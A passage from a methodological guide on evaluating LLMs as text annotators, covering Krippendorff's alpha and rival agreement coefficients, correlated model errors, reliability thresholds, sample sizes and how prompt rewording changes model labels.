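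Human coders must also work from the same instructions as the models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recoded texts from 14 political science studies themselves and deliberately did not discuss difficult cases. Such discussions produce shared interpretations that are not in the codebook, so the models would have lacked them. Most projects do hold training sessions, which raise human–human agreement relative to human–model agreement in a way that the written codebook does not explain.

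Another model comes closest to being another coder. It can work from the same prompt without seeing the first model's labels, and another team can use it as long as its developer offers it or the team can download it. Two models that label the data separately are independent in Hayes and Krippendorff's sense, but they can still make the same mistakes.

### Errors that models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Separately, pairs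 of more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

The chance figures are easy to exceed, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people presumably fall for the same ones. Newer models' errors are no more varied. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4%.

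In yes-or-no coding, two coders who are both wrong always give the same label, so what matters is whether they are wrong about the same units. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven model families and three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. In two of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a label as an error if it differed from the people's majority, calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models, and converted the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

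effective votes = number of models ÷ [1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation]

Nine models would count as nine independent votes if their errors were unrelated, and as one if their errors always coincided. In the first dataset, the average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so they counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. In the other datasets, they counted as 2.4 and 2.5. Simulated panels of ten people, with labels drawn from the 100 available for each item, counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

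Neither rewording the prompt nor changing the temperature made the nine models more independent. The effective number of independent models was 2.17 with a reworded prompt and 2.15 with the labels in reverse order. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Models from different developers were almost as strongly correlated as models from the same developer (0.39 against 0.44), so mixing developers adds little independence.

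Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous items, since a majority of 100 people can be narrow. Ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the effective number was still 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Alpha among Kohli's nine models was between 0.55 and 0.58, but it doesn't measure how often they were wrong together. In the first dataset, all nine gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels contradicted the human majority. Pooled alpha counts each of those 29 as perfect agreement among the models. If five different models all found the security frame in speeches 6 and 7, they would raise pooled alpha in the same way as five runs of one model.

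Groups of people can also be too similar. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, mention crowd workers from one region and graduate students who share an office, whose high agreement may not extend to anyone else. Recruiting more widely helps less with models, because the available models resemble one another.

### Comparing a model with people

Researchers compare models with human coders in several ways. The table shows the result of each for the ten speeches, with the corresponding value for the human coders where there is one. Ten speeches are far too few for a real decision, but they show how much the result depends on the design.

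| Measure | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled alpha, one run | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Pooled alpha, five runs | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mean human–model alpha | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Alpha against the majority label | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Mean alpha after the model replaces one person | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Cross-kappa between people and model | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
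| Average advantage probability | 1.00 | 0.80 | – |

**Pooled alpha** indicates how reproducible the mixed team's labels are. This is useful if people and models will share the coding of the full data set in the same proportions as in the reliability sample. It is a poor guide to whether the model can work alone, because it depends on how many people and model runs the researcher included.

Comparing human–model alpha with human–human alpha avoids that problem. The researcher calculates alpha for each person with the model and for each pair of people, then compares the averages. Adding identical runs of the model doesn't change these averages. For the ten speeches, the model agrees with people more than they agree with each other under the original prompt (0.87 against 0.73), but much less under the reworded prompt (0.42).

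*Tiny Moves* (2026) uses this design to check a model that looks for errors, and also calculates a pooled alpha. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which studies how research papers describe their human annotators, reports a human–model alpha of 0.606 for the best of six models, compared with 0.585 between people. A difference of 0.02 hardly shows that the model is the better coder, but it suggests that the model is no worse than another person with the same instructions.

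How demanding the comparison is depends on the human coders. Almost any model can match the agreement between two careless coders. But if the two coders trained together for weeks, an equally careful outsider might not agree with them as well as they agree with each other. A low human–model alpha also doesn't show why the labels differ. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rule may permit both labels.

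**Alpha against a majority label** replaces the people's labels with a single reference, which makes it easy to report. The model with the original prompt reaches 1.00 because it gave the majority label every time. The measure does not show that the people split two to one over speeches 4 and 5, and it has no obvious passing mark. Persons B and C reach only 0.81 and 0.79, even though their own labels helped determine the majority.

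Alpha also depends on the rule for forming the reference. *Tiny Moves* also uses a stricter consensus, in which an error counts only if both people flagged it. If the reference marked a speech as containing the security frame only when all three people said so, alpha for the original prompt would drop from 1.00 to 0.79, even though the model's labels would be the same.

**Replacing one person at a time** with a model keeps the number of coders constant. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replace one person's labels with the model's, recalculate alpha, and repeat this for each person. If the average of the recalculated alphas is within a margin of the original, they consider the model statistically indistinguishable from a human coder.

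The method is less sensitive in large groups because, as He and colleagues derive, the effect of one replacement is inversely proportional to the number of coders. In their test on film ratings with 19 people, alpha was 0.199 both before and after GPT-4o mini replaced one person, but using random labels instead lowered it only to 0.164. With 43 people judging the truthfulness of political statements, random labels lowered alpha from 0.098 to 0.090.

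Another difficulty is that He and colleagues base the margin on the difference in alpha between two groups of people, which may be close to zero by chance. On the political statements, the model failed the test even though alpha rose only from 0.098 to 0.100. A model also fails their test if it raises alpha too much. This makes sense if the study is about the variety of human readings, but not if the researcher wants one label per text and the model supplies it more consistently than people do.

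**Cross-replication reliability** treats the people and the model as two groups that have labelled the same units. Wong and colleagues designed it for groups of people, using four million judgements of facial expressions in videos from Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Their coefficient, cross-kappa, has the same form as alpha, but it pairs each label only with labels from the other group when calculating both observed and expected disagreement.

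High agreement within each group does not show that the groups agree with each other. Coders in Mexico City had an agreement of 0.45 on whether a face showed contentment, and coders in Kuala Lumpur had 0.64, but cross-kappa between the cities was −0.03. Each group applied its own idea of contentment fairly consistently. The same could happen with a model that has high repeated-run agreement and a set of well-trained people.

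Cross-kappa can also be low because coders within each group disagree with one another. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal reliabilities. For awe, cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.08, but agreement within each city was about 0.12, so the normalised value was 0.69.

When one of the groups is a model, its own reliability is unclear. Agreement between repeated runs is available, but it measures stability. If identical runs count as a reliability of 1, the normalised values for the two prompts in the ten-speech example are 1.01 and 0.52. Sampling error can push this ratio above 1. Cross-kappa, like Cohen's kappa, is also lenient when the two sides use a label at different rates. For the reworded prompt, cross-kappa is 0.44, slightly above the mean human–model alpha of 0.42.

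The alternative annotator test leads to a decision instead of a coefficient. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one person at a time and check, for each unit, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. A significance test then shows whether the model does at least as well as the excluded person, within a margin that allows for the model's lower cost. They suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.2 for experts. With a margin of 0.2, the model can lose to the expert on up to 20 more units per 100 than it wins. If the model passes against at least half of the people, the researcher may use it in place of human coders.

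Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three human coders and 50 to 100 units. If the ten speeches were representative of a very large sample and the margin were 0.2, the original prompt, whose labels match A's exactly, would pass against A, B and C. The reworded prompt would pass only against C and therefore fail overall.

Calderon and colleagues also report the average advantage probability, the share of units on which the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. Ties count in the model's favour, which explains why the reworded prompt still reaches 0.80. A model gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority label and never taking a minority view. Low agreement among the people adds noise that can prevent a good model from passing the test, but a model may also pass simply because the people were careless. They therefore want researchers to report human–human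 agreement alongside the result.

The test needs the same people to label every unit, which is rare in crowdsourced data. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet this requirement. Their own test draws several human labels for each unit, usually three, replaces one at random with the model's label and recalculates alpha. It repeats this over many resamples of the units. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than a margin, which by default is a tenth of the difference between human alpha and 1. With a human alpha of 0.73, the margin is 0.027.

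In tests of 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the best prompting method for each model, 95 passed, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the methods were chosen using the same data as the test. Results varied greatly by task. On restaurant reviews, every model passed and most raised alpha from 0.72 to about 0.79. On a dataset about loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90, replacing one in three labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowered it to 0.57.

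Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because the margin grows as people disagree more. In their simulations, even a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. When they simulated two groups of people with different perspectives, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. They suggest running the test separately within each group if the smaller group matters to the study. A bias shared by the people and the model is harder to address, because it looks like agreement in any test that uses human labels as the standard.

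## How high alpha should be

A model can agree with human coders as closely as they agree with each other and still be of little use if the human labels are unreliable, so researchers also compare alpha with a fixed minimum. They usually use Krippendorff's minimums, 0.80 for reliable data and 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

### Where the thresholds come from

The figure of 0.80 goes back to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. According to Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), the remark was about correlations. When people code two variables with an alpha below 0.80, the correlation between them tends to be statistically insignificant, because random coding errors weaken it. If the true correlation is 0.50 and both variables have an alpha of 0.80, the observed correlation will be about 0.40. With alphas of 0.667, it will be about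 0.33.

Krippendorff's argument holds only if disagreements are random. Disagreements that follow a pattern can strengthen a correlation or even create one. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, data with an alpha of 0.8 could still be misleading when coders overused one label. Models' disagreements often follow a pattern. In the ten-speech example, the reworded prompt added positive labels and removed none, and in the test by Fang and colleagues, all seven of the model's errors were one point too high.

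The lower threshold began as a cautious suggestion. It became a convention in computational linguistics after an influential 1996 paper by Jean Carletta, according to Artstein and Poesio's survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*. By 2004 Krippendorff was calling 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" (quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*), and he considered even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Kimberly Neuendorf concluded in a 2002 textbook, which Artstein and Poesio also cite, that 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 in most situations, and that opinions differ greatly about anything lower.

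Many papers instead describe their results with the words Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. Hughes applies almost the same words to alpha.

| Value | Krippendorff | Landis and Koch |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | Too low | Slight |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | Too low | Fair |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | Too low | Moderate |
| 0.60 to 0.667 | Too low | Substantial |
| 0.667 to 0.80 | Tentative conclusions only | Substantial |
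| Above 0.80 | Reliable | Almost perfect |

The Landis and Koch labels are arbitrary descriptions of the strength of agreement and aren't tied to what the data can be used for. "Substantial agreement" can mean an alpha of 0.62, which Krippendorff would reject even for tentative conclusions.

Krippendorff also meant his standard for separate, interchangeable coders. Twenty identical runs of the reworded prompt brought pooled alpha to 0.84 without improving any label, so a pooled alpha that exceeds 0.80 only because of repeated runs does not meet his standard.

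### Why the lower bound matters

If two coders agree on 90 of 100 texts and the labels are balanced, alpha is 0.80. Resampling the texts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.68 to 0.90. The coders reach the 0.80 threshold in this sample, but their alpha for the whole collection could be barely above 0.667.

It is safer to require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the threshold. For two coders and balanced labels, an observed alpha of 0.90 meets this stricter 0.80 standard with about 75 texts. An observed alpha of 0.85 needs about 430 because it leaves less room for sampling error.

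Some papers report instead that alpha is significantly greater than zero. Hayes and Krippendorff call this test irrelevant, because the question is whether the data fall too far short of perfect reliability. With 100 texts and balanced labels, an alpha of 0.30 would easily pass this test, even though the coders would disagree on 35 of them.

### Rare labels

In the parliament where the security frame is rare, 90 agreements in 100 were slightly worse than chance. Suppose two coders do a little better and agree on two positive texts and 88 negative ones. Their 200 labels then include 14 positives and 186 negatives, compared with 100 of each in the balanced case:

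balanced labels: alpha = 1 − 199 × 10 ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.80

rare positives: alpha = 1 − 199 × 10 ÷ (14 × 186) = 0.24

Artstein and Poesio show that, when a label is rare, coefficients of this kind come close to the proportion of one coder's positive texts that the other coder also marked positive. If the ten disagreements split evenly, each coder marked seven texts positive and they agreed on two of them, so the proportion is 2/7, or about 0.29. The 88 agreed negatives barely affect the coefficient. Artstein and Poesio consider this justified, because coders who give nearly every text the common label will agree most of the time whether or not they can recognise the rare one.

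However, an alpha based on so few positives is unstable. If one coder had changed their label on one of the ten disputed texts, alpha would have risen from 0.24 to 0.35 if the coders then agreed on a positive, or to 0.26 if they agreed on a negative. In the balanced case, settling one dispute raises alpha only from 0.80 to 0.82. The 95% interval for the rare case runs from about −0.06 to 0.55.

When a label is rare, alpha can differ by more than 0.1 between two prompt wordings because the model changed its label for one text. The thresholds are also harder to reach. If two coders label 100 texts and 14 of their 200 labels are positive, they can disagree on at most two texts and still reach an alpha of 0.80.

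### The dispute over chance correction

Feinstein and Cicchetti, writing about kappa in 1990, called it a paradox that coders could agree on most cases and still get a low coefficient. They also noted that coders who favor different labels can score higher than coders who favor the same one. Gwet notes that both problems also affect other coefficients with the same type of chance correction, including alpha. For example, if two coders each mark 80 of 100 texts positive and agree on 80 texts, alpha is 0.38. If one marks 60 positive and the other 40, and they still agree on 80 texts, alpha is 0.60, even though they disagree about how common the label is.

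Gwet's alternative, AC1, changes the estimate of chance agreement:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = sum of [ share of label × (1 − share of label) ] ÷ (number of permitted labels − 1)

In the rare case, 7% of the labels are positive. Chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.93 + 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) ÷ 0.87 = 0.885. Alpha's chance agreement for the same data is 0.87. It is calculated as if guessing coders used the labels at the observed rates, so they would often agree on the common label. Gwet instead assumes that guessing coders would use all labels about equally often, and treats uneven shares as a sign that the coders were not guessing.

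Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) make a broader objection in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*. They examined 22 measures, identified 24 mostly unstated assumptions, and illustrated them with 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities". *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) restates their central complaint that alpha and kappa treat coders as if they deliberately labelled at random as much as possible. Real coders read the texts and guess only when they are unsure, so much less of their agreement should be due to chance than these measures assume.

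Experimental evidence supports this. *Why agreement estimators fail to estimate their estimands* compared six measures with the judgements of human coders. Alpha, pi and kappa estimated chance agreement at more than four times the level shown by the coders' behaviour, and underestimated true reliability by more than half. AC1 did best in most of the tests. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) also compares the random rating that such measures assume with what raters do. It defines reliability as true agreement with chance agreement removed.

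In the simulation in *Factors affecting intercoder reliability*, Maxwell's RE did better than both AC1 and alpha. RE sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of permitted labels, which is 0.5 when the labels are yes and no.

Krippendorff replied that most of Zhao, Liu and Deng's discoveries came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language", as quoted in the rejoinder *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*. He argued that data with little variation contain little information about reliability. If almost every text is negative, the coders have had few chances to show that they can recognize positive ones. He proposed two measures of that information to report alongside alpha, much as researchers report the power of a statistical test.

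Part of the disagreement is about the word "reliability". Krippendorff's critics want to know how much of the coders' agreement was more than guesswork, while he wants to know whether the data can be trusted to distinguish the texts. *Do not force agreement* (2016) accuses him of redefining the term, and says he once treated intercoder reliability and intercoder agreement as synonyms.

For a researcher who wants to study the rare texts, Krippendorff's question is the more useful one. AC1 can be high when the coders have never agreed on a positive:

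| 100 texts | Both positive | Both negative | Disagree | Alpha | AC1 | Maxwell's RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rare positives | 2 | 88 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.885 | 0.80 |
| No agreed positives | 0 | 90 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.890 | 0.80 |
| Person finds five positives, model always answers "no" | 0 | 95 | 5 | −0.02 | 0.947 | 0.90 |

Losing both agreed positives slightly raises AC1, and a model that ignores the text gets the highest AC1 in the table. Gwet's reasoning fails for such a model because ignoring the text is what makes its labels uneven. AC1 and RE also depend on how many labels the codebook allows. In the balanced case, adding a third label that nobody uses raises AC1 to 0.87 and RE to 0.85 but doesn't change alpha.

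The experiments show that alpha is a poor estimate of how often people guess. A low alpha on a rare label is therefore not proof of careless coding. The counts are more informative than any of the coefficients because they show that the coders agreed on two positives and disagreed on ten texts.

### How many texts are enough

Alpha can be calculated for a sample of any size, as Krippendorff writes, but ten texts are too few to estimate it precisely. Fang and colleagues obtained an interval alpha of 0.222 from ten student conversations. Resampling those conversations gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to 0.54. If the model had given a 0 to just one of the two goals that the expert scored 0, alpha would have been 0.44.

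The test still helped find a fault in the prompt. All seven errors went in the same direction, which would happen less than 2% of the time if errors in either direction were equally likely. The researchers read the model's explanation for one error and found that the model was taking into account whether a goal was measurable and actionable, although it was supposed to score only how specific the goal was.

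Krippendorff's rule for the minimum sample is that each label should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a program for qualitative coding, also gives sample sizes for two coders that depend on the required alpha and the significance level. For two coders, the expected number of chance agreements on a label is the number of texts multiplied by the square of the label's share, so the rule requires:

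| Share of the rarer label | Texts needed for five chance agreements |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 20% | 125 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 7% | about 1,020 |
| 5% | 2,000 |

Twenty texts satisfy this rule when the labels are balanced, but that is far too few for a narrow confidence interval. As labels become rarer, the number of texts required quickly exceeds what most projects can pay people to code.

A cheaper solution is to choose texts so that the rare label appears more often, as Fang and colleagues advise. This helps show whether the coders can apply the rule, but it also changes alpha. Suppose two coders each recognise 90% of the true positives, wrongly mark 5% of the negatives, and make their errors independently. In a random sample with 5% true positives, their alpha would be about 0.41. In a sample with 50% true positives, it would be about 0.72, although their percentage agreement would fall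 from 90% to 86%. Researchers should not present the 0.72 as the reliability of labels for the whole collection.

Researchers who revise a prompt also need separate texts to test it on. If they keep changing it until alpha passes 0.80 on one set, some of the improvement will be due to luck. Fang and colleagues recommend using 10–20% of the expert-labelled texts to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose among them, and 20–30% to test the chosen prompt once. With 100 labelled texts, that leaves only 20 to 30 for calculating the final alpha.

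### A fixed threshold or the people's own agreement

Fang and colleagues want researchers to set a target for the model before coding begins, based on what the study needs. They also warn against expecting near-perfect agreement from a model when human coders agree only moderately. In their example, agreement among four coders with PhD-level expertise was above 0.85, so Fang and colleagues expected something similar from the model, and its 0.222 was clearly too low.

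A fixed threshold does not take into account how difficult the task is. If two people make independent errors on balanced yes-or-no labels, an error-free coder's alpha with either of them is about the square root of their alpha with each other:

| Alpha between two people | Alpha between an error-free coder and either person |
|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 |

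When human–human alpha is 0.49, a model that is always right would still miss the 0.80 threshold, because the human coders' errors lower its agreement with them. Its alpha with them would still be above 0.49, so human–human alpha is not a strict upper limit for the model, although Fang and colleagues' advice might suggest that it is. In this example, a model that reached only 0.49 with the human coders would be making as many errors as a person.

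These figures are based on the assumption that every text has a right answer. When texts are ambiguous, a low alpha may accurately describe how differently people read them. Insisting on 0.80 may then encourage researchers to simplify the codebook until it covers only what is easy to agree on. For example, they might keep a rule about the word "security" but drop one about treating climate change as a threat.

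Using agreement between the human coders as the standard avoids this, but it does not show whether anyone's labels are good enough. If human–human and human–model alpha are both 0.40, the model agrees with people as much as they agree with each other, but both values are still far below 0.667.

The human figure may also be too high for a fair comparison. Training sessions can inflate it, and Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, lists other practices that do, such as recruiting close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, and letting coders settle doubtful cases by consensus.

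It makes sense to apply the two standards to different figures. The fixed threshold should apply to human–human alpha, which shows whether the codebook produces usable labels. Researchers should then compare human–model alpha with human–human alpha on the same texts and report a confidence interval for the difference. If human–human alpha falls below the threshold, a model that matches the human coders doesn't solve the problem, and the researchers would have to improve the codebook or study the disagreement itself.

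The right threshold for alpha depends on how the labels will be used. Reidsma and Carletta report that Krippendorff advises testing reliability for the "distinctions that matter" and examining how unreliable data would affect the conclusions. If a study combines "threat mentioned" and "threat central to the speech" into one category, disagreements between those two labels don't affect its results, so alpha should be calculated after combining them.

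### What alpha does not mean

An alpha of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and alpha can be negative. With two coders it can approach −1, if they use two labels equally often and never agree. With more coders it cannot fall as far, because three people choosing between yes and no cannot all disagree with one another. Some guides wrongly state that alpha runs from 0 to 1, and Statistics How To adds that 0 means perfect disagreement. The mistake may come from Krippendorff's own guide, which gives 0 to 1 as the range that matters for reliability and attributes lower values to systematic disagreement or sampling error.

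*K-Alpha Calculator* interprets a negative alpha as systematic disagreement, but a small negative value can also occur when a model's labels have no connection with the texts. This is why the model that always answers "no" has an alpha of −0.02, even though it does not read the texts in the opposite way to the person.

A high alpha does not show that the labels are valid, even when the interval is narrow and the sample large. Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. They will agree less often than two analysts with the same outlook, so their advice is less reliable. But when both say "buy", we have more reason to believe them. Similarly, agreement between coders who tend to make different mistakes is better evidence that a label is correct than agreement between two similar models.

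## Experiments that reword a prompt without changing its meaning

In the ten-speech example, rewording the prompt lowered pooled alpha from 0.80 to 0.58. To find out how often rewording has a similar effect with real texts, researchers run a model on the same texts with several prompts that should mean the same thing, and compare the labels. In some of these experiments the labels differed on fewer than 2% of texts, while in others alpha between two wordings fell below 0.3. The results varied partly because the experiments used different texts, labels and models, and partly because of how they were designed. Some rewordings changed the meaning slightly, and some labels would have changed on a second run of the same prompt.

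### Early results with GPT-3.5

Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, had GPT-3.5 classify the text of 234 German-language web pages as news or not news. The text still contained menus and other clutter. Reiss wrote ten instructions, used each at temperatures of 0.25 and 1, and repeated every combination ten times.

Two of the instructions were identical except that one used "classify" and "classification" where the other used "rate" and "rating". Alpha between them was at most 0.6. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, alpha averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.70.

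Random variation accounts for some of this disagreement but can't account for most of it. Half of the comparisons used a temperature of 1, at which even two runs of the same instruction had an alpha below 0.8. At the lower temperature, however, repeated runs had an alpha above 0.9, and taking the most common label from ten runs of each instruction did not raise the alpha between "classify" and "rate" above 0.6.

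The ten instructions did not all have the same content, however. Reiss adapted the first from a codebook for human coders, and it was much more detailed than the other nine. It appears in nine of the 45 pairs. Even if all nine had the lowest alpha, 0.24, the remaining 36 pairs would average only 0.48, so the detailed instruction is not the main reason for the low figures. Changing "classify" to "rate" may also alter the meaning. The instruction asked for an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model told to "rate" a page might be more likely to return a value like 0.7.

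Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg turned this kind of comparison into a general procedure in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1 for 12 labelling tasks on six datasets, including senators' tweets, party manifestos and survey answers. For each task, they ran the original prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts and calculated alpha across the runs. The average alpha was above 0.8 for most tasks.

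They then used PEGASUS, a paraphrasing program, to write ten new versions of the prompt at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0. At higher temperatures, the new versions can differ more from the original. They did not change the part of the prompt that listed the permitted labels.

Alpha across the paraphrases mostly fell as they became looser, and for some tasks it fell quickly even at low temperatures. The four least stable tasks were:

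- judging whether *New York Times* articles were positive, negative or neutral
- the same task with short articles only
- judging whether tweets about Donald Trump were for him, against him or neither
- guessing whether a person voted for Biden or Trump from a profile that left out party and ideology

When Barrie and colleagues repeated these four tasks with GPT-4o mini, the labels were more stable, except for the voter profiles, where stability was about the same. Those profiles lacked the most useful information, which a better model cannot supply.

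The prompt for the two newspaper tasks told the model to label each article as positive or negative, but then offered neutral as a third label. This inconsistency may have contributed to the low values, because a paraphrase could easily give more weight to one instruction than to the other.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

At high temperatures, PEGASUS can garble a prompt or drop a crucial word. The prompt for party manifestos asked whether they were left-wing or right-wing on economic issues. If a paraphrase dropped "on economic issues", the model would be answering a different question. Alpha could then fall because the instructions differed, as it would if some human coders were missing a page of the codebook.

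Barrie and colleagues accept this because they want researchers to see at what point a prompt stops working. They are more worried when alpha falls at low temperatures, and advise reading any paraphrase that brings alpha below 0.8. Many of their low-scoring paraphrases had kept the original meaning. Still, a curve over all 25 temperatures combines sensitivity to phrasing with loss of instructions, and only the low-temperature end gives much evidence about sensitivity to phrasing.

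Even carefully checked paraphrases can differ in meaning. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade the answers of other models, which also involves choosing from a fixed set of labels. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each grading prompt, and people checked that the task was the same. In one pair of prompts, the model judges whether a response is "understandable" under the first and "clear and easy to comprehend" under the second. A dense but correct explanation might meet the first standard but not the second.

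An automatic measure of similarity in meaning would not have detected this. The prompts scored 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1 on such a measure, and the score had almost no correlation (−0.11) with how well the resulting labels agreed.

More serious mistakes can also go unnoticed. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) explain why they withdrew an earlier version of their test of grading prompts. One template reversed the meaning of the answers, so models that judged a statement consistently appeared to contradict themselves, which inflated the measured disagreement for every model.

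### Whether interpretive tasks are less stable

Liu (2026) argues in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* that wording matters much more when a task depends on interpretation than when it depends on factual knowledge. Liu wrote 20 prompts for each of two tasks, half formal and half conversational, and ran them on two models at temperature 0. In the interpretive task, the models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a location or a number. In the factual task, they rated 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire".

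On the question types, accuracy depended heavily on the prompt:

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.546 | 0.718 | 0.808 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.392 | 0.578 | 0.756 |

GPT-4o mini did best when the prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer, and worst when the prompt asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. A researcher who used only the second prompt would have concluded that the model gets almost half the questions wrong.

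On the fact-checks, average accuracy hardly varied between prompts. Liu measured it with a graded score, which gives partial credit for near misses:

score = 1 − (distance between the two ratings ÷ largest possible distance)

The mean score was 0.763 for GPT-4o mini and 0.709 for Llama, and every prompt scored within 0.02 of its model's mean. But this measure leaves little room for prompts to differ. Liu sampled 200 statements from each of the six ratings, so if the ratings are equally spaced, a model that always answered "half true" would score 0.70 with any prompt.

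The same formula makes agreement between prompts look high. Two sets of ratings drawn at random from the six steps would have an average agreement of 0.61. If both sets were drawn at random from the same three neighbouring steps, the average would be 0.82.

When Liu counted only identical ratings, agreement between pairs of fact-checking prompts ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. On the question-type task, GPT-4o mini's agreement averaged about 0.71. The most consistent pair of fact-checking prompts agreed no more often than an average pair on the supposedly less stable task. With six equally common labels, chance agreement would be 0.17, so 0.71 would correspond to an alpha of about 0.65, and 0.46 to about 0.35.

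Liu's claim is based instead on how much agreement varied between pairs of prompts. The standard deviation was over 0.1 for the question types and about 0.05 to 0.06 for identical fact-check ratings. This shows that some wordings of the question task produced unusually different labels, while disagreement was more even across the fact-checking prompts. A low standard deviation does not imply high agreement, since it would be zero if every pair of twenty prompts disagreed on half of the texts.

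The fact-checking prompts also defined every rating, while the question-type prompts only listed the names of the six types. These definitions may have reduced the effect of rewording the fact-checking prompts, regardless of what role factual knowledge played.

Other experiments support a narrower version of the claim. Subasic and colleagues used five wordings of each grading prompt with five models and calculated Fleiss' kappa. Agreement was highest when the model could compare a response with a text in front of it:

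| What the model judged | Average kappa | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a given text supports the answer (1–5) | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| Whether the answer is correct, given a reference answer (1–5) | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| Whether a reply is interesting (yes or no) | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Whether a reply is understandable (yes or no) | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Overall quality of an answer (1–10) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.42 |

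The average over all tasks and models in the paper's results table is 0.40, although the text gives 0.24. The model mattered as much as the task. When judging correctness, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85 and Qwen3-VL only 0.20.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models on four tasks and also found the largest effect on one that calls for judgement. Rewording reduced agreement roughly three times as much when models rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 as it did on the next most affected task. Coherence was still the least stable task when they reduced the scale to two labels, so the extra room for disagreement on a five-point scale does not fully explain the result.

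### How a small change can flip a label

Camuffo and colleagues tested how wording affects a single item. They asked a language model to choose, from an investor's viewpoint, between two business models, one selling eco-friendly children's clothes by subscription and the other selling sustainable clothing to millennials. They ran each of five wordings of the question 20 times and recorded both the answer and its probability.

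Replacing "likely" with "probable" shifted the result by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Replacing "is more likely to succeed" with "has the greater likelihood of success" shifted it by 16.5 points. The largest effect came from moving the phrase about the investor's viewpoint to the end of the question. This version differed from the other four by 8 to 28 points.

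The reordered question may have a slightly different meaning, because "more likely to succeed from your viewpoint as an investor" could refer to success as an investor defines it, such as a high return. The experiment used only one pair of businesses, so it cannot show how many labels would change in a whole dataset. Alpha cannot be calculated either, because it requires several units. The significance tests concern repeated runs on this pair and do not extend to other texts.

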